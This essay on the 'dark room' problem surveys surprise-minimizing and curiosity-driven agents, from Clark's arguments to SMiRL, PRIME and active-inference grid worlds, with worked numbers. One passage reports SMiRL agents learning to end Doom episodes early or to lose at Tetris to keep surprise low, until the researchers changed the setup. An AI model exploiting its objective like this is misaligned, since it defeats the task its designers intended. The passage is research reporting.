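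One explanation is that agents seek to reduce their errors at a good rate. In Krupnik's account of the empty refrigerator, this rate determines how good a person feels. Clark discusses a version by Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Linda Smith, in which an agent seeks experiences that keep improving its predictions. Suppose an infant can watch a blank screen, random static, or a simple game. Over three minutes, the infant's errors are 0, 0 and 0 for the blank screen, 3, 3 and 3 for the static, and 3, 2 and 1 for the game. An agent that minimizes total error would watch the blank screen, but one that seeks falling error would watch the game, because the error falls only there. Oudeyer and Smith built this rule into robots, which then chose the activities they were getting better at.

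The rule would get an agent away from the feeder, where there is no error left to reduce, but only if the rise in error at the start of a new activity counts for less than the progress that follows. Suppose the agent is sitting in the Homeostatic Room with an error of 0 when it picks up a puzzle. Its error rises to 3, then falls back to 0 as it solves the puzzle. If the rise and the fall count equally, the total is 0, the same as for doing nothing. With equal counting, the total over any period is the error at the start minus the error at the end, so no activity can beat sitting still in a place without error.

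People who seek falling error might enjoy a rollercoaster because it produces a burst of prediction error that is over within minutes. But each fall in error follows an equal rise, so the ride is worth taking only if relief counts for more than alarm. This seems true of many people on rollercoasters. Few people would set off a smoke detector for the relief of switching it off, though, so it is plainly false of most other alarms.

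Clark objects more generally to rules of this kind. He imagines a dark room with a computer screen that presents an endless supply of puzzles, each simple but not too simple. The occupant's predictions improve steadily until the next puzzle appears, so an agent that seeks falling prediction error never has a reason to leave. A proposal by Daniel Little and Friedrich Sommer has the same problem. Their agent looks for conditions that vary in a complex but still predictable way. Clark imagines giving it a stock of small colored tiles, which it could arrange into larger and larger patterns for the rest of its life.

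Clark concludes that for any goal stated purely in terms of information, some environment will satisfy it in an endless but trivial way. These environments are imagined, but real ones sometimes come close. Clark mentions addiction and obsessive behavior, and losing a weekend to a puzzle game is similar to being in the room with the screen. A theory is not wrong just because it predicts that some people will get stuck there. But most people eventually stop playing and go to see someone, and the rate of error reduction gives them no reason to prefer a friend to a sufficiently well-made game.

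### Moving the goalposts

Clark distinguishes three traps that a theory of this kind has to avoid. In the "Death Trap", the agent starves in the dark. In the "Boredom Trap", it stays alive but seeks only what it already expects. In the "Merely Modest Exploration Trap", it explores only as far as is useful, whereas people seem to value novelty, play and personal growth for their own sake. The Homeostatic Room removes only the first of these traps.

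Clark rejects the reply that the surprise a brain minimizes has nothing to do with the boredom a person feels. He argues that conscious experience depends on what the brain does and should make sense in light of it. He gives a two-part answer instead.

The first part concerns the body. The brain predicts signals from the gut, the blood and the other organs as well as from the outside world. Older structures beneath the cortex help give high precision to the prediction errors that matter to the animal. Clark counts exercise and company among an animal's basic needs, along with food and water. A drip and a thermostat provide neither exercise nor company, so a person in the Homeostatic Room would still have errors to correct. Sun and Firestone could add a treadmill and a companion, but life in the room would then start to resemble ordinary life.

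The second part is culture. People fill their surroundings with new books, paintings, theories and games, which give them new things to predict. A pianist learns to reduce errors about melodies and finger movements, and a mathematician about numbers and theorems, but neither runs out of errors because other people keep composing, publishing and criticizing. In Clark's phrase, people "continually move the goalposts" for their own learning. He also uses culture to explain Schwartenbeck and colleagues' idea that agents may value a state for the number of other states it opens up. People who grow up among art and science learn to give high precision to such states.

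Clark's appeal to culture explains well why a concert pianist never finishes learning. It explains less clearly why anyone would leave the Homeostatic Room, where nobody produces new work and the goals stay fixed. Culture can influence an occupant only through what that person learned before going in. A student who has learned to love music will miss it at McGill, but he then leaves because of that learned preference. Clark seems content with this, since he writes that our "social and intellectual histories" explain most of the modern mind. The origin of culture is also a difficulty. Clark calls culture a kind of spin-off from building rich models of the world, but people who were satisfied with the feeder would have had little reason to make things like cave paintings.

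*Cultivating creativity* (Constant, Friston and Clark, 2024) uses a simulation to test the idea of changing surroundings. It starts from the "Enlightened Room Problem", the question of how a predictive agent could seek anything truly different from what it already knows. Constant, Friston and Clark accept that such an agent leaves dark rooms only if it is "equipped with the beliefs that it should escape".

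Their agents start in the middle of a 100-by-100 grid, where 250 squares contain rewards. An agent can see only its own square and the eight around it, and it plans one move ahead. It has 100 moves to reach the edge and collect as many rewards as it can. The researchers ran 100 agents under each of four conditions. In the first, nothing changed. In the second, every ten moves they loosened the agent's beliefs about where its moves would take it. In the third, they scattered the rewards again on every move, and in the fourth they did both. They measured how varied an agent's movements were as the entropy of its choices among the nine squares.

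| Condition | Average rewards collected | Average moves to reach the edge | Variety of movement, % of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 2.98 | 50.0 | 0.05 |
| Beliefs change | 2.88 | 75.8 | 50.2 |
| Rewards move | 2.43 | 62.7 | 33.8 |
| Both change | 2.18 | 58.0 | 66.6 |

When nothing changed, 99% of the agents went in a straight line to the edge. In the three changing conditions, agents took more varied paths, but on average they collected fewer rewards and took longer. Constant and colleagues report this trade-off and point to a few exceptional agents. The best of them, agent 47, collected three rewards and reached the edge in 50 moves, by a more varied path than the agents in the unchanging world. But it was the only one of the 300 agents in the changing conditions to finish that fast, and an occasional lucky path is to be expected among that many.

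It is also easy to score well on the measure of variety, since an agent that moved at random would come close to the maximum. Constant and colleagues reply that something can be creative even if chance produced it. They point to modern artists who let paint drip unpredictably, but somebody chose which of those canvases to keep.

In all four conditions, the researchers gave the agents a strong aversion to whatever square they were on, so that they would not stay put. This is the most important detail for the Homeostatic Room, because it meant that no square could work as a feeder. Even a square with a reward became unpleasant once the agent arrived. The simulation shows that changing surroundings can vary the path of an agent that already cannot stay still, but not that changing surroundings or minimizing surprise would get a contented agent to move.

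### A loved poem and a last trip

Sun and Firestone give two more examples against the view that people leave the room so that they can predict better later. People return to a favorite poem or song although they already know what comes next. A terminally ill patient may finally take the exciting trip she has always wanted, even though she has little time left to use anything she learns. Seth and colleagues describe some of these pursuits as rare. Sun and Firestone answer that this "has things backwards", because art, adventure and kindness are a large part of what makes a human life worth living.

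Any account based on information has trouble explaining the poem. A reader may find new meaning in it on the tenth reading, which fairly counts as learning, but this is less plausible for a pop song on its hundredth playing, or for the talk that the McGill students kept requesting. An account based on the rate of error reduction does somewhat better, because people forget. After a year the reader has lost a few lines, and recovering them reduces error again. If this were the whole explanation, people should enjoy a half-forgotten poem most and get little from one they know perfectly. But some people recite a favorite poem to themselves every night, which suggests that forgetting is only part of the explanation.

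Culture explains why there are poems, and why this reader came to love this one. But the cultural practices Clark describes push people toward new things, and this reader is returning to a poem they already know. Constant and colleagues suggest that artworks please people by providing irregular surroundings in which to reduce error, but a reader who knows the poem by heart can already predict its irregularities.

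A simple preference for the poem explains why the reader rereads it, but not why the reader ever puts it down. An agent that minimizes cross-entropy would read its favorite poem forever, whereas one that minimizes divergence from a preferred mixture would give the poem only a share of its time. The second agent behaves as readers do, but only because its preferences already specify the size of that share.

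The trip is less of a problem for expected free energy than Sun and Firestone suggest, because an agent with an information term, like the rat on its last move, will seek knowledge it can never use. An account based on the rate of error reduction doesn't require a later benefit either, because progress is rewarding as it happens. But on that account, a journey to the Himalayas is no better than a good supply of puzzles at the bedside if both improve the patient's predictions at the same pace. The account also does little to explain why a patient might want to spend her last weeks in the village where she grew up.

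Minimizing divergence over a whole life explains unexpectedly well why people want to do something once before they die. Suppose a woman's preferred life is 95% home and 5% travel, and she has never traveled. The divergence is 0.051 nats. If she spends 1% of her life traveling, it falls to 0.025 nats, so the first percent reduces the divergence slightly more than the next four together. The gain is largest for whatever is still missing. This explanation requires an agent that already wants to travel and keeps a record of its past, whereas the scores in the earlier examples depend only on what comes next.

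Clark's answer covers both examples. He thinks that an informational goal has to explain only why people have brains that can assign value, and that those brains can then serve "any project that we have embraced". The patient's trip need not reduce her surprise, now or later, just as a couple using contraception need not be trying to have children. This is probably the most believable of the replies. It also gives up the first step of the dark room argument, that an agent does everything in order to minimize surprise. The patient travels because she values the trip, and minimizing surprise helps explain only how she became able to value anything.

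## Game-playing programs rewarded for avoiding surprise

The terminally ill patient sets off on her trip because she already values it. To find out what avoiding surprise can produce on its own, we need an agent that starts with no values. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) built such an agent in *SMiRL*, short for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning". In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, gets a numerical reward after each one, and gradually develops a strategy for choosing actions that earn more reward. The reward usually comes from the task, such as the points in a game, but SMiRL's reward depended only on how familiar each new situation was.

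### How the program worked

Each run of a game, called an episode, started with an empty record, and every step had three parts:

1. The program chose an action, and the game moved to a new state.
2. The program calculated the probability of that state under a density, a probability distribution fitted to the earlier states of the same episode. The reward was the logarithm of this probability, which is surprise with the sign reversed.
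3. The program added the new state to its record and refitted the density.

A standard learning algorithm then adjusted the strategy to earn more reward over a whole episode. For Tetris, the researchers used a board four squares wide and ten high, and the density was the share of time each square had been full. If a square has been full 10% of the time, finding it full adds 2.30 nats of surprise, and finding it empty adds 0.11. The program summed these amounts over all 40 squares.

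The program chose its actions using the state of the game and the statistics of the density, because an action changes both the program's situation and what will count as familiar later. Berseth and colleagues give the example of a robot in changeable weather. Building a shelter is unfamiliar at first, but conditions inside vary much less than those outside, so the robot is less surprised in the long run.

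When the density is accurate, the average surprise in an episode equals the entropy of the states. SMiRL therefore comes close to minimizing H(s), the entropy of the sensations alone. Friston had denied that living things minimize this quantity.

### Skill in a disruptive world

Programs trained on the task's own reward could already play these games. SMiRL mattered in 2019 because it learned to play them without that reward. In Tetris it played almost perfectly and stopped losing games. Pieces keep arriving whatever the player does, and if they pile up, the board keeps taking new shapes. A player can therefore avoid surprise by clearing rows, which keeps the board looking much as it did earlier. SMiRL did as well as a program penalized only for losing, probably because it received a reward at every step rather than one signal at the end.

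In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, SMiRL learned to dodge fireballs. It also learned to make a simulated humanoid robot brace itself at the edge of a cliff and stay on a pedestal while the researchers pushed it and threw boxes at it. Programs that sought novelty, by contrast, built increasingly varied heaps in Tetris, and their robots jumped off the cliff.

SMiRL was worse at finding calm places it had not yet visited. In a game set in a haunted house, enemies chased the player, and doors whose positions changed led to a room the enemies could not enter. SMiRL alone explored too little to reach this room. When the researchers added a bonus for visiting new locations, it learned to search for the doors, which meant more surprise early in the episode but much less later. Seth and colleagues offer the same trade as an explanation of curiosity, but SMiRL needed a separate bonus to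 learn it.

Berseth and colleagues chose these tasks because the worlds were unstable, meaning that disruptive events happened without the player causing them. They measured this instability by comparing the entropy of the states under random play with the entropy reached by SMiRL and by RND, a novelty-seeking program. A negative sum of the two differences indicates a disruptive world.

| Game | RND minus random play | SMiRL minus random play | Sum |
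|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 11.3 | −56.9 | −45.6 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Space Invaders | 1.9 | −10.2 | −8.3 |
| Gravitar | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

In Tetris, random play is almost as disorderly as deliberate novelty-seeking, so a program has to learn how to keep the game orderly. SMiRL has little to learn in Berzerk, where random play is almost as orderly as SMiRL can make it. The sum is a crude measure, though. SMiRL reduced entropy more in Gravitar than in Tetris, yet Gravitar counts as calm because RND raised entropy by more than SMiRL reduced it. The researchers expected SMiRL to do poorly on most Atari games, which resemble those in the last two rows.

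An appendix reports that in Doom, SMiRL at first learned to end the episode as soon as possible, because the game then returned it to a familiar starting position. The researchers had to switch on "god mode", in which the player cannot die. In Tetris, quickly stacking pieces into a single tower and losing would also keep entropy low, so they prevented this by making the episode, and its record of past states, continue after a loss. SMiRL learned to survive these games only after these changes. It had none of the innate expectations that make fatal states surprising on Friston's account, so an early death was a kind of dark room for it.

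### Idleness in a calm world

Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, tested the same reward in two simple worlds. In Butterflies, the player moves around a map where butterflies flutter at random. The surprise-avoiding program learned to catch them, since a caught butterfly no longer changes the scene. In Maze, where the player has to find an exit and nothing else moves, the program learned to stand still.

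Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, observed the same thing in a building with four rooms, some empty and some full of flashing lights. SMiRL stayed in the empty rooms or turned to face a wall. The program could see only the squares near it, so it could avoid surprise by looking at an orderly part of the world, without having to make the world orderly.

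What a program can see and how it models what it sees thus affect what it learns to do. Berseth and colleagues suggest that designers could even set tasks by choosing which observations to include. Thornton's four camera robots, which differed only in how they calculated probabilities, are a similar case. The Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road, seems to be a real example. Fickinger and colleagues found that SMiRL did better there than the other methods they tried, and they explain that avoiding surprise meant avoiding the cars. In Hugessen and colleagues' tests, the surprise-avoiding program scored zero on the same game. The two teams used different learning algorithms and training arrangements, so it is hard to know which difference was responsible, but the goal of minimizing surprise did not by itself determine what the program would do.

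### Getting used to the dark

The example of the agent with the room and the meadow can show why SMiRL settles down where a person supposedly would not. Suppose the agent now learns its expectations by counting, and has so far seen food 12 times, grass 5 times, rain twice and darkness once. Dividing each count by the total of 20 gives the same expectations as before, so the agent still favors the meadow. Then someone shuts it in the dark room, where every observation adds one to the count for "dark". The table gives the average surprise the agent would expect from its next observation in each place if the door opened.

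| Dark observations since the door closed | Dark room (nats) | Meadow (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 1.43 | 1.35 |
| 6 | 1.31 | 1.39 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 1.82 |

The agent leaves if the door opens after five dark observations but chooses to stay if it opens after six, and every further moment in the dark strengthens its reason for staying. A longer history would only delay this change. If all four counts had started ten times higher, it would have taken 55 dark observations instead of six.

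An agent that plans ahead, as SMiRL's strategy can, may enter the dark room without being shut in. Suppose it has to make its next 30 observations in either the room or the meadow. In the room, the first few are very surprising and the later ones hardly at all, for a total of 30.6 nats. In the meadow, the total averages at least 30.9 nats, even if the agent already knows exactly how often each thing occurs there. The agent therefore enters the room and waits to get used to it. The same foresight would lead the robot to build its shelter.

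If the agent's expectations are fixed, the room's surprise is still 3.00 nats after a thousand dark observations, and the agent leaves whenever it can. Both agents minimize surprise under a model and differ only in whether experience can change it. The standard reply, that a dark room is surprising to creatures like us, therefore depends on the expectations being fixed.

Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, explains that active inference usually treats the probabilities an agent gives to observations as fixed while it makes decisions, and the agent acts to provide evidence for them. But Kiefer writes that a preference distribution separate from the agent's predictive model "is not a deep feature of active inference". In some versions, a single model supplies both the predictions and the preferences. If that model learns from everything the agent sees,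 the agent is in the same position as the one that does the counting.

### The noisy television

Long before SMiRL, researchers had tried the obvious alternative of rewarding a program for seeking surprise, usually by rewarding prediction errors. Such a program leaves a dark room at once because it can predict everything there. But if the next room contains a television showing static, the program can never predict the next pattern of dots, so its errors and its reward stay high and it watches forever.

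This is the noisy television problem. Fickinger and colleagues explain it with a formula. If every place looks different from every other, the entropy of what an agent observes splits into two parts:

H(observations) = average noise in the places it visits + H(places it visits).

An agent can increase the total entropy by visiting more places or by staying where its observations are more random. If it can divide its time freely, it maximizes the total by giving each place a share proportional to e^h, where *h* is the entropy of the observations there. Suppose three rooms are dark, with *h* = 0, and a fourth has ten lights that each switch at random between two colors. The lights have 1,024 equally likely patterns, so *h* is 6.93 nats, and the agent spends 99.7% of its time watching them.

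RND, whose reward is a kind of prediction error, was distracted in much this way in Fickinger and colleagues' building. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) recount in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* that researchers responded to this problem by rewarding a fall in error instead, as in Oudeyer and Smith's robots. Epistemic value also avoids the problem, as the example of the fair die shows.

### Programs that switch direction

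Another response is to combine the two directions. Simply adding them would not work, because rewarding and penalizing the same quantity partly cancel out, leaving a weaker version of whichever has more weight. The methods below therefore alternate between the two, and they differ in what triggers a switch.

In *A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2022) trained a program to seek surprise for the first half of each episode and avoid it for the second. After two million steps of this, the program trained briefly with rewards for 12 tasks involving simulated walkers and a robot arm. It scored 6% higher overall than an otherwise identical program that only sought surprise. The advantage was large for a four-legged robot learning to walk (635 against 460) but absent for a two-legged robot learning to run (531 against 535). In a Doom scenario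 with enemies that throw fireballs, the program scored 510, compared with 462 for one that only avoided surprise.

These scores come after training on the tasks' own rewards, so they show that the mixture is good preparation, not that it leads to useful behavior by itself. A timetable is also a strange account of motivation, because it in effect makes the program leave the dark room and return to it at set times, regardless of what it has found.

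Fickinger and colleagues instead let two strategies take turns controlling the same player. Explore earns reward for surprise during Control's turn, and Control earns reward for avoiding it. If Explore leaves the player in front of the flashing lights, Control can walk to a dark room, so Explore earns little. Explore earns more by moving the player to a part of the building where Control has to find a different dark room. The researchers define a dark room as a state whose observations have the least possible entropy. They prove that if Control can always reach one in a set number of steps, the game takes the player to within that number of steps of every state.

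The proof thus treats dark rooms as stops on the way to other parts of the environment, but it requires them to be everywhere. In the experiment, the combined program visited all four rooms during training and more rooms per episode than SMiRL or RND. It keeps exploring because Explore counteracts Control, which still tends to shut the program in. For example, Control learned to lock a door, which made it harder for Explore to get back to the lights.

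Hugessen and colleagues tried to let the world decide. Before each episode, their program chooses whether to seek or avoid surprise, and it gradually favors the direction in which it has more influence:

influence = |entropy reached − entropy under random play| ÷ entropy under random play.

Suppose random play gives an entropy of 10, seeking surprise raises it to 15, and avoiding surprise lowers it to 8. The influences, which are the changes as fractions of 10, are then 0.5 and 0.2, so the program will mostly seek surprise. It learned to seek surprise in Maze, where it found the exit. It learned to avoid surprise in Tetris, where it survived, and on a large Butterflies map, where it caught more than half of the butterflies.

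On a small Butterflies map, however, the program made the wrong choice. Even random play catches most of the butterflies there, so catching the rest changes little, and the program learned to avoid them. The same happened on the large map when the researchers crowded it with butterflies. In some other games, such as Seaquest, a program trained on the score reached about the same entropy as random play, so neither seeking nor avoiding surprise was a good guide to playing well. The rule does get a program out of a dark room, where random play produces little entropy and seeking surprise can produce much more. But because the rule rewards influence over entropy, it also gives a high reward to a program that finds a television and sits in front of it.

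### Changing the sign

The dark room also appears within active inference if the agent learns its preferences. Pazem, Krumm and colleagues (2024), in *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)*, built an agent that stores its model of the world as a network of links and strengthens the links that lead to correct predictions. At first the agent has no goal, so the researchers let the model supply the preferences. The agent prefers whatever it expects to happen next, averaged over the actions it might take. The expected free energy of an action then reduces to

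G = D[p(next state | action) ‖ p(next state)],

which measures how much choosing that action changes the prediction. By the usual rule of minimizing G, this agent would choose the actions from which it expected to learn least, and Pazem and colleagues note that it would stay where it expected the least surprise, as in the dark room.

The proposed remedy is a scaling parameter, ζ. The agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(ζG). Suppose it has two actions, with G values of 0 and 0.69. It takes the second action a third of the time when ζ is −1 and two-thirds of the time when ζ is +1.

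The researchers tested this on a grid of nine squares, where several squares smelled the same, so the agent had to work out its position from its recent moves. They trained 30 agents at each setting and measured how many steps in a row an agent could predict correctly, out of a maximum of 80. The average was about 60 for agents that moved at random (ζ = 0), 69 with ζ at +1 and 50 with ζ at +3. At +3, the drive to explore may have been so strong that agents returned to familiar squares too rarely to learn them well. The researchers did not run these goalless agents with a negative ζ, so the dark room is only a theoretical result for them.

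A positive ζ solves the problem by making the agent maximize expected free energy. Pazem and colleagues argue that this still serves the larger aim of minimizing surprise, because an agent that learns now will be less surprised later. That is reasonable, but the researchers, rather than the agent, make ζ positive for the learning phase. When they later give the agent a target, it goes back to minimizing expected free energy.

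### One reward for both directions

In July 2026, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, proposed a reward that would not need a switch. It consists of the information an action is expected to give about how the world works, minus a penalty for noise:

reward = information gain − λ × irreducible surprise.

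Irreducible surprise is the expected surprise that would remain if the agent knew exactly how the world works, and information gain is the rest. The simple cases below use a λ of 0.5, as in the experiments.

| Option | Expected surprise (nats) | Irreducible part (nats) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor that turns left or right, not yet explored | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| The same corridor, once known | 0 | 0 | 0 |
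| Dark room | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Meadow, once its frequencies are known | 1.03 | 1.03 | −0.51 |
| Television showing throws of a fair die | 1.79 | 1.79 | −0.90 |

With this reward, the agent explores the corridor and ignores the television, whereas an agent rewarded for surprise would keep watching it. The exact information gain is difficult to calculate, so the program mostly relied on a substitute, a bonus that shrinks each time it repeats an action in a similar situation.

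Furutanpey and Dustdar tested the program, PRIME, on small versions of Butterflies and Maze, with 15 runs for each method. The Maze column gives the share of episodes in which a program reached the exit, measured over its best stretch of 20 episodes.

| Program | Butterflies caught per episode | Maze, best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 2.29 | 0.00 |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 0.01 |
| RND | 3.26 | 1.00 |
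| PRIME | 3.47 | 0.79 |
| Trained on the task's own reward | 4.11 | 0.93 |

PRIME succeeded at both tasks with the same settings, whereas SMiRL failed in the maze. But RND also succeeded at both, and it did better than PRIME in the maze. The butterflies' random movement did not trap RND the way a noisy television would. Furutanpey and Dustdar suggest that the noise is nearly the same everywhere in these worlds, which makes prediction error a fair guide to what remains to be learned. A world with both quiet and noisy regions would have tested the penalty better.

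PRIME later got worse at the maze, and by the end of training it reached the exit in only 4% of episodes. The other programs without a task reward declined too. The theory predicts this, because there is nothing left to learn in a fully explored maze. Furutanpey and Dustdar write that the dark room problem does not arise for their agent, since nothing in its reward favors a narrow range of states. This is true only while there is something to learn. Once the agent knows how often the meadow yields food, grass and rain, the meadow scores −0.51 and the dark room 0, so the agent goes to the dark room and stays there. Furutanpey and Dustdar recommend saving the program when it performs best and then training it on a task's reward, which would give it a reason to keep going to the exit.

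## The grid world with a written-in goal: preferred observations and reward compared

An active inference agent gets its goals from a preference distribution that somebody has to write, whereas a program trained on reward gets them from the task's reward. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) compares four ways of writing this distribution in a grid world of nine squares.

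### Four ways to write down a goal

The grid is three squares by three, with no obstacles. An agent starts in the top left corner, and its goal is the bottom right corner, four moves away. It always sees which square it occupies, but it has to learn where each action takes it. Of the 256 possible sequences of four moves, six lead to the goal, each made up of two moves right and two moves down.

The preference distribution gives every square a probability. A "hard" distribution puts almost all the probability on one square, while a "soft" one lets it fall off gradually with distance from that square. The researchers either used the final goal at every step or set a different goal for each step, so that the goals formed a trail from one corner to the other, which they call goal shaping. They trained ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes of five steps each.

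| Preferences | Success |
|---|---|
| Hard, with a trail | All ten agents in every episode from the 8th on |
| Soft, with a trail | Fewer than ten agents in several episodes, even after the 17th |
| Soft, final goal only | At least six agents in most episodes; 15% of all steps spent at the goal |
| Hard, final goal only | At least six agents in most episodes; 14.2% of all steps spent at the goal |

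An agent can't reach the goal before its fifth and last step, so it can spend at most 20% of its steps there. Figures of 15% and 14.2% therefore correspond to success in roughly 75% and 71% of episodes. There were only ten agents of each kind, so the difference is weak evidence of whether soft or hard preferences work better without a trail.

Agents that followed a trail settled on a single route and learned less about where their actions would have taken them from other squares. Agents with only a final goal made more mistakes but discovered all six routes. Torresan and colleagues suggest that these agents might cope better if something blocked a route, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

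Torresan and colleagues wrote the preference for the goal corner into the agents, so none of the agents discovered that it was worth reaching. They argue that minimizing free energy does not by itself produce goal-directed behavior, and that specifying a preference distribution "effectively corresponds to the design of a reward function". Hard goals resemble rewards that come only at the end of a task, soft goals resemble rewards for partial success, and a trail resembles the intermediate rewards that designers often add to speed up learning. If the researchers had put the goal in the starting corner, agents running the same program would have had no lasting reason to leave it.

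### From preferences to rewards and back

We can make the comparison with reward exact. Schwartenbeck and colleagues already defined the utility of an outcome as the logarithm of its preferred probability, and Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025), in *Decision, Inference, and Information*, use the same definition to connect active inference with standard decision theory. Let C(o) be the preference distribution, as before, and set the reward for an observation to

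r(o) = ln C(o).

If a place yields observations with frequencies f(o), its average reward is

Σ f(o) r(o) = Σ f(o) ln C(o) = −H(f, C).

Maximizing expected reward is therefore the same as minimizing cross-entropy. To go the other way, we exponentiate the rewards and scale the results to add up to one:

C(o) = exp(r(o)) ÷ Σ exp(r(o)).

Suppose a designer unfamiliar with active inference gives the agent in the meadow the rewards in the top row of the table below. The remaining rows show those rewards converted into preferences and back.

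| | Food | Grass | Rain | Dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 2.48 | 1.61 | 0.69 | 0 |
| exp(reward) | 12 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Preference | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| ln C | −0.51 | −1.39 | −2.30 | −3.00 |

The agent's preferences have not changed since the first example. The rewards in the bottom row are all 3.00 lower than those in the top row, but subtracting the same amount from every reward does not change which plan the agent chooses among plans of equal length. In the designer's terms, the dark room gives no reward and the meadow gives an average of 1.86 per observation. Friston's reply that a dark room is surprising to creatures like us then means that a dark room gives such creatures little reward.

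In terms of reward, SMiRL was unusual because its reward function in effect changed as the agent became familiar with its surroundings, whereas an agent with a fixed C has a fixed reward function.

Torresan and colleagues note that large active inference programs often take the reward from a standard reinforcement-learning task and treat it as one more observation, which the agent prefers to see. Whether the goal is called a reward or a preference may therefore matter less than what else is in the agent's score.

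### What the translation leaves out

If we double every reward, an agent that only maximizes expected reward makes the same choices as before. An agent that minimizes expected free energy may not, because doubling the rewards leaves the information term as it was. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, makes this explicit with a scale, λ, that multiplies the rewards before we turn them into preferences. The agent then ranks its options by

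expected reward + (1/λ) × expected information gain.

When λ is very large, the agent in effect only maximizes reward. When it is small, curiosity can distract the agent from its task.

On its last move, the rat went to the cue and got no food because the cue offered 0.33 nats more information than an upper arm, while the arm was better by only 0.29 nats on the rat's preferences. If we multiply the rewards by anything above 1.13, the rat enters an arm instead, even though it still ranks food, an empty arm and neither in the same order. A designer who writes down an agent's preferences therefore also decides, perhaps without noticing, how curious the agent will be.

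Reward maximization also leaves out the entropy of the predicted outcomes. That entropy made the meadow better than the larder for Schwartenbeck and colleagues. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) accordingly treats the whole distribution of desired outcomes, not reward, as the real objective of active inference. An active inference agent tries to match the distribution of its future outcomes to C, rather than get as much as possible of whatever C ranks highest.

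In a strange example of this difference, grid-world agents with only a final goal came to rate some sequences of moves that failed above sequences they knew would succeed. To see how this can happen, suppose an agent prefers the goal with probability 0.92 and each of the other eight squares with probability 0.01. It compares a familiar route, which reaches the goal on the fourth move, with an untried sequence it knows so little about that it considers all nine squares equally likely after every move. The table adds up the four moves.

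| Plan | Average surprise under the preferences (nats) | Entropy of the predicted squares (nats) | Risk (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar route to the goal | 13.90 | 0 | 13.90 |
| Untried sequence | 16.41 | 8.79 | 7.62 |

An agent that maximizes reward takes the familiar route, where average surprise is lower, while one that minimizes risk (average surprise minus entropy) tries the unknown route. The entropy here comes from the agent's ignorance rather than from variety in the world, but both count the same in the formula.

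Torresan and colleagues describe this as a hidden drive to explore. Once an agent has followed the untried sequence and found out where it leads, the attraction disappears. Their agents mostly still reached the goal because they added up the probabilities of all sequences that began with the same move and chose the move with the highest total, rather than following the sequence with the best score.

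The result also depends on the scale of the rewards. If the goal has a reward of 1 and every other square a reward of 0, and we multiply these rewards by β, the familiar route has the lower risk only when β exceeds 15.8, which makes the goal more than seven million times as probable as any other square. If the reward instead falls by 1 for each move away from the goal, a β of 4.4 is enough, because the familiar route earns some reward at each step. This fits Torresan and colleagues' suggestion that soft preferences limit the mistake.

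### When active inference earns the most reward

In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) worked out when the two approaches lead to the same actions. They define preferences as in the last example, with C proportional to exp(βR), where R is the reward for a state. As β grows without limit, C puts all its probability on the states with the highest reward. They prove that, in this limit, the sequence of actions with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward. If several sequences tie on expected reward, the agent prefers those that keep its future states varied and its observations informative.

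The proof assumes that the agent knows how its actions change the world and which states are rewarding, and that it infers its current state exactly. Even then, an agent that chooses the best fixed sequence of actions can earn less than one that plans to react to what it sees. Suppose a door leads with equal probability to one of two rooms. A reward of 1 lies on the left in one room and on the right in the other, and the agent can see which room it has entered. Another path leads to a certain reward of 0.6. The sequences "door, then left" and "door, then right" each earn 0.5 on average, so an agent that compares fixed sequences takes the 0.6. An agent that plans to choose left or right after seeing the room goes through the door and earns 1.

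Standard active inference compares fixed sequences of actions, and Da Costa and colleagues show that it is guaranteed to choose the reward-maximizing action only when it plans one move ahead. Sophisticated inference has this guarantee for any finite number of moves. It works backward from the last decision, much as someone who wants to be at the grocery store works out that they need to drive there, and so should first put on their shoes. They add that working versions of sophisticated inference usually only approximate the agent's beliefs, so the guarantee does not fully apply to them.

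In the Homeostatic Room, an agent that minimizes risk chooses the meadow over the feeder at the original strength of its preferences, because the meadow offers variety. If we strengthen the preferences by a factor of more than 1.66, it chooses the feeder. At that threshold, its preferred probability of food is about 0.77, up from 0.60. The limit in which active inference provably maximizes reward is far beyond this threshold, so an agent that meets the condition on β will stay at the feeder like any other reward maximizer. A defender therefore cannot use the same agent both to explain why people leave the room by their desire for variety and to claim the optimality result.

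Da Costa and colleagues do not think people only maximize reward. They cite experiments in which people explore and keep their options open, and they propose testing this by comparing how well different models fit people's choices. That is a fair test, although a model that adds a reward for information to ordinary reward could fit many of the same choices.

### What information is worth

A rat that can plan to follow the cue doesn't need an information term to visit it. Wei calls an agent that plans this way Bayes-optimal, and measures the value of information by how much worse an agent does if it plans as though it will never learn from later observations.

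This value differs from information gain. For the rat with time to use the cue, following it raises the average of ln C from −1.61 to −0.50, so the cue is worth 1.11. If food mattered ten times as much, the cue would be worth 11.1, but the rat would still gain only 0.69 nats of information. On the last move, the cue is worth nothing to a rat that wants only food, though the information gain is still 0.69. The information term in expected free energy is thus a rough stand-in for the value of information, and its size does not depend on what is at stake.

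Wei compares two agents with a Bayes-optimal agent. One minimizes expected free energy, and the other is a naive agent with the same rewards but no information term. Both plan as if they will learn nothing on the way, though they do update their beliefs as they act. Wei derives an upper limit on how much reward each loses relative to the Bayes-optimal agent. The limit is lower for the agent with the information term, and the difference grows in proportion to the information available.

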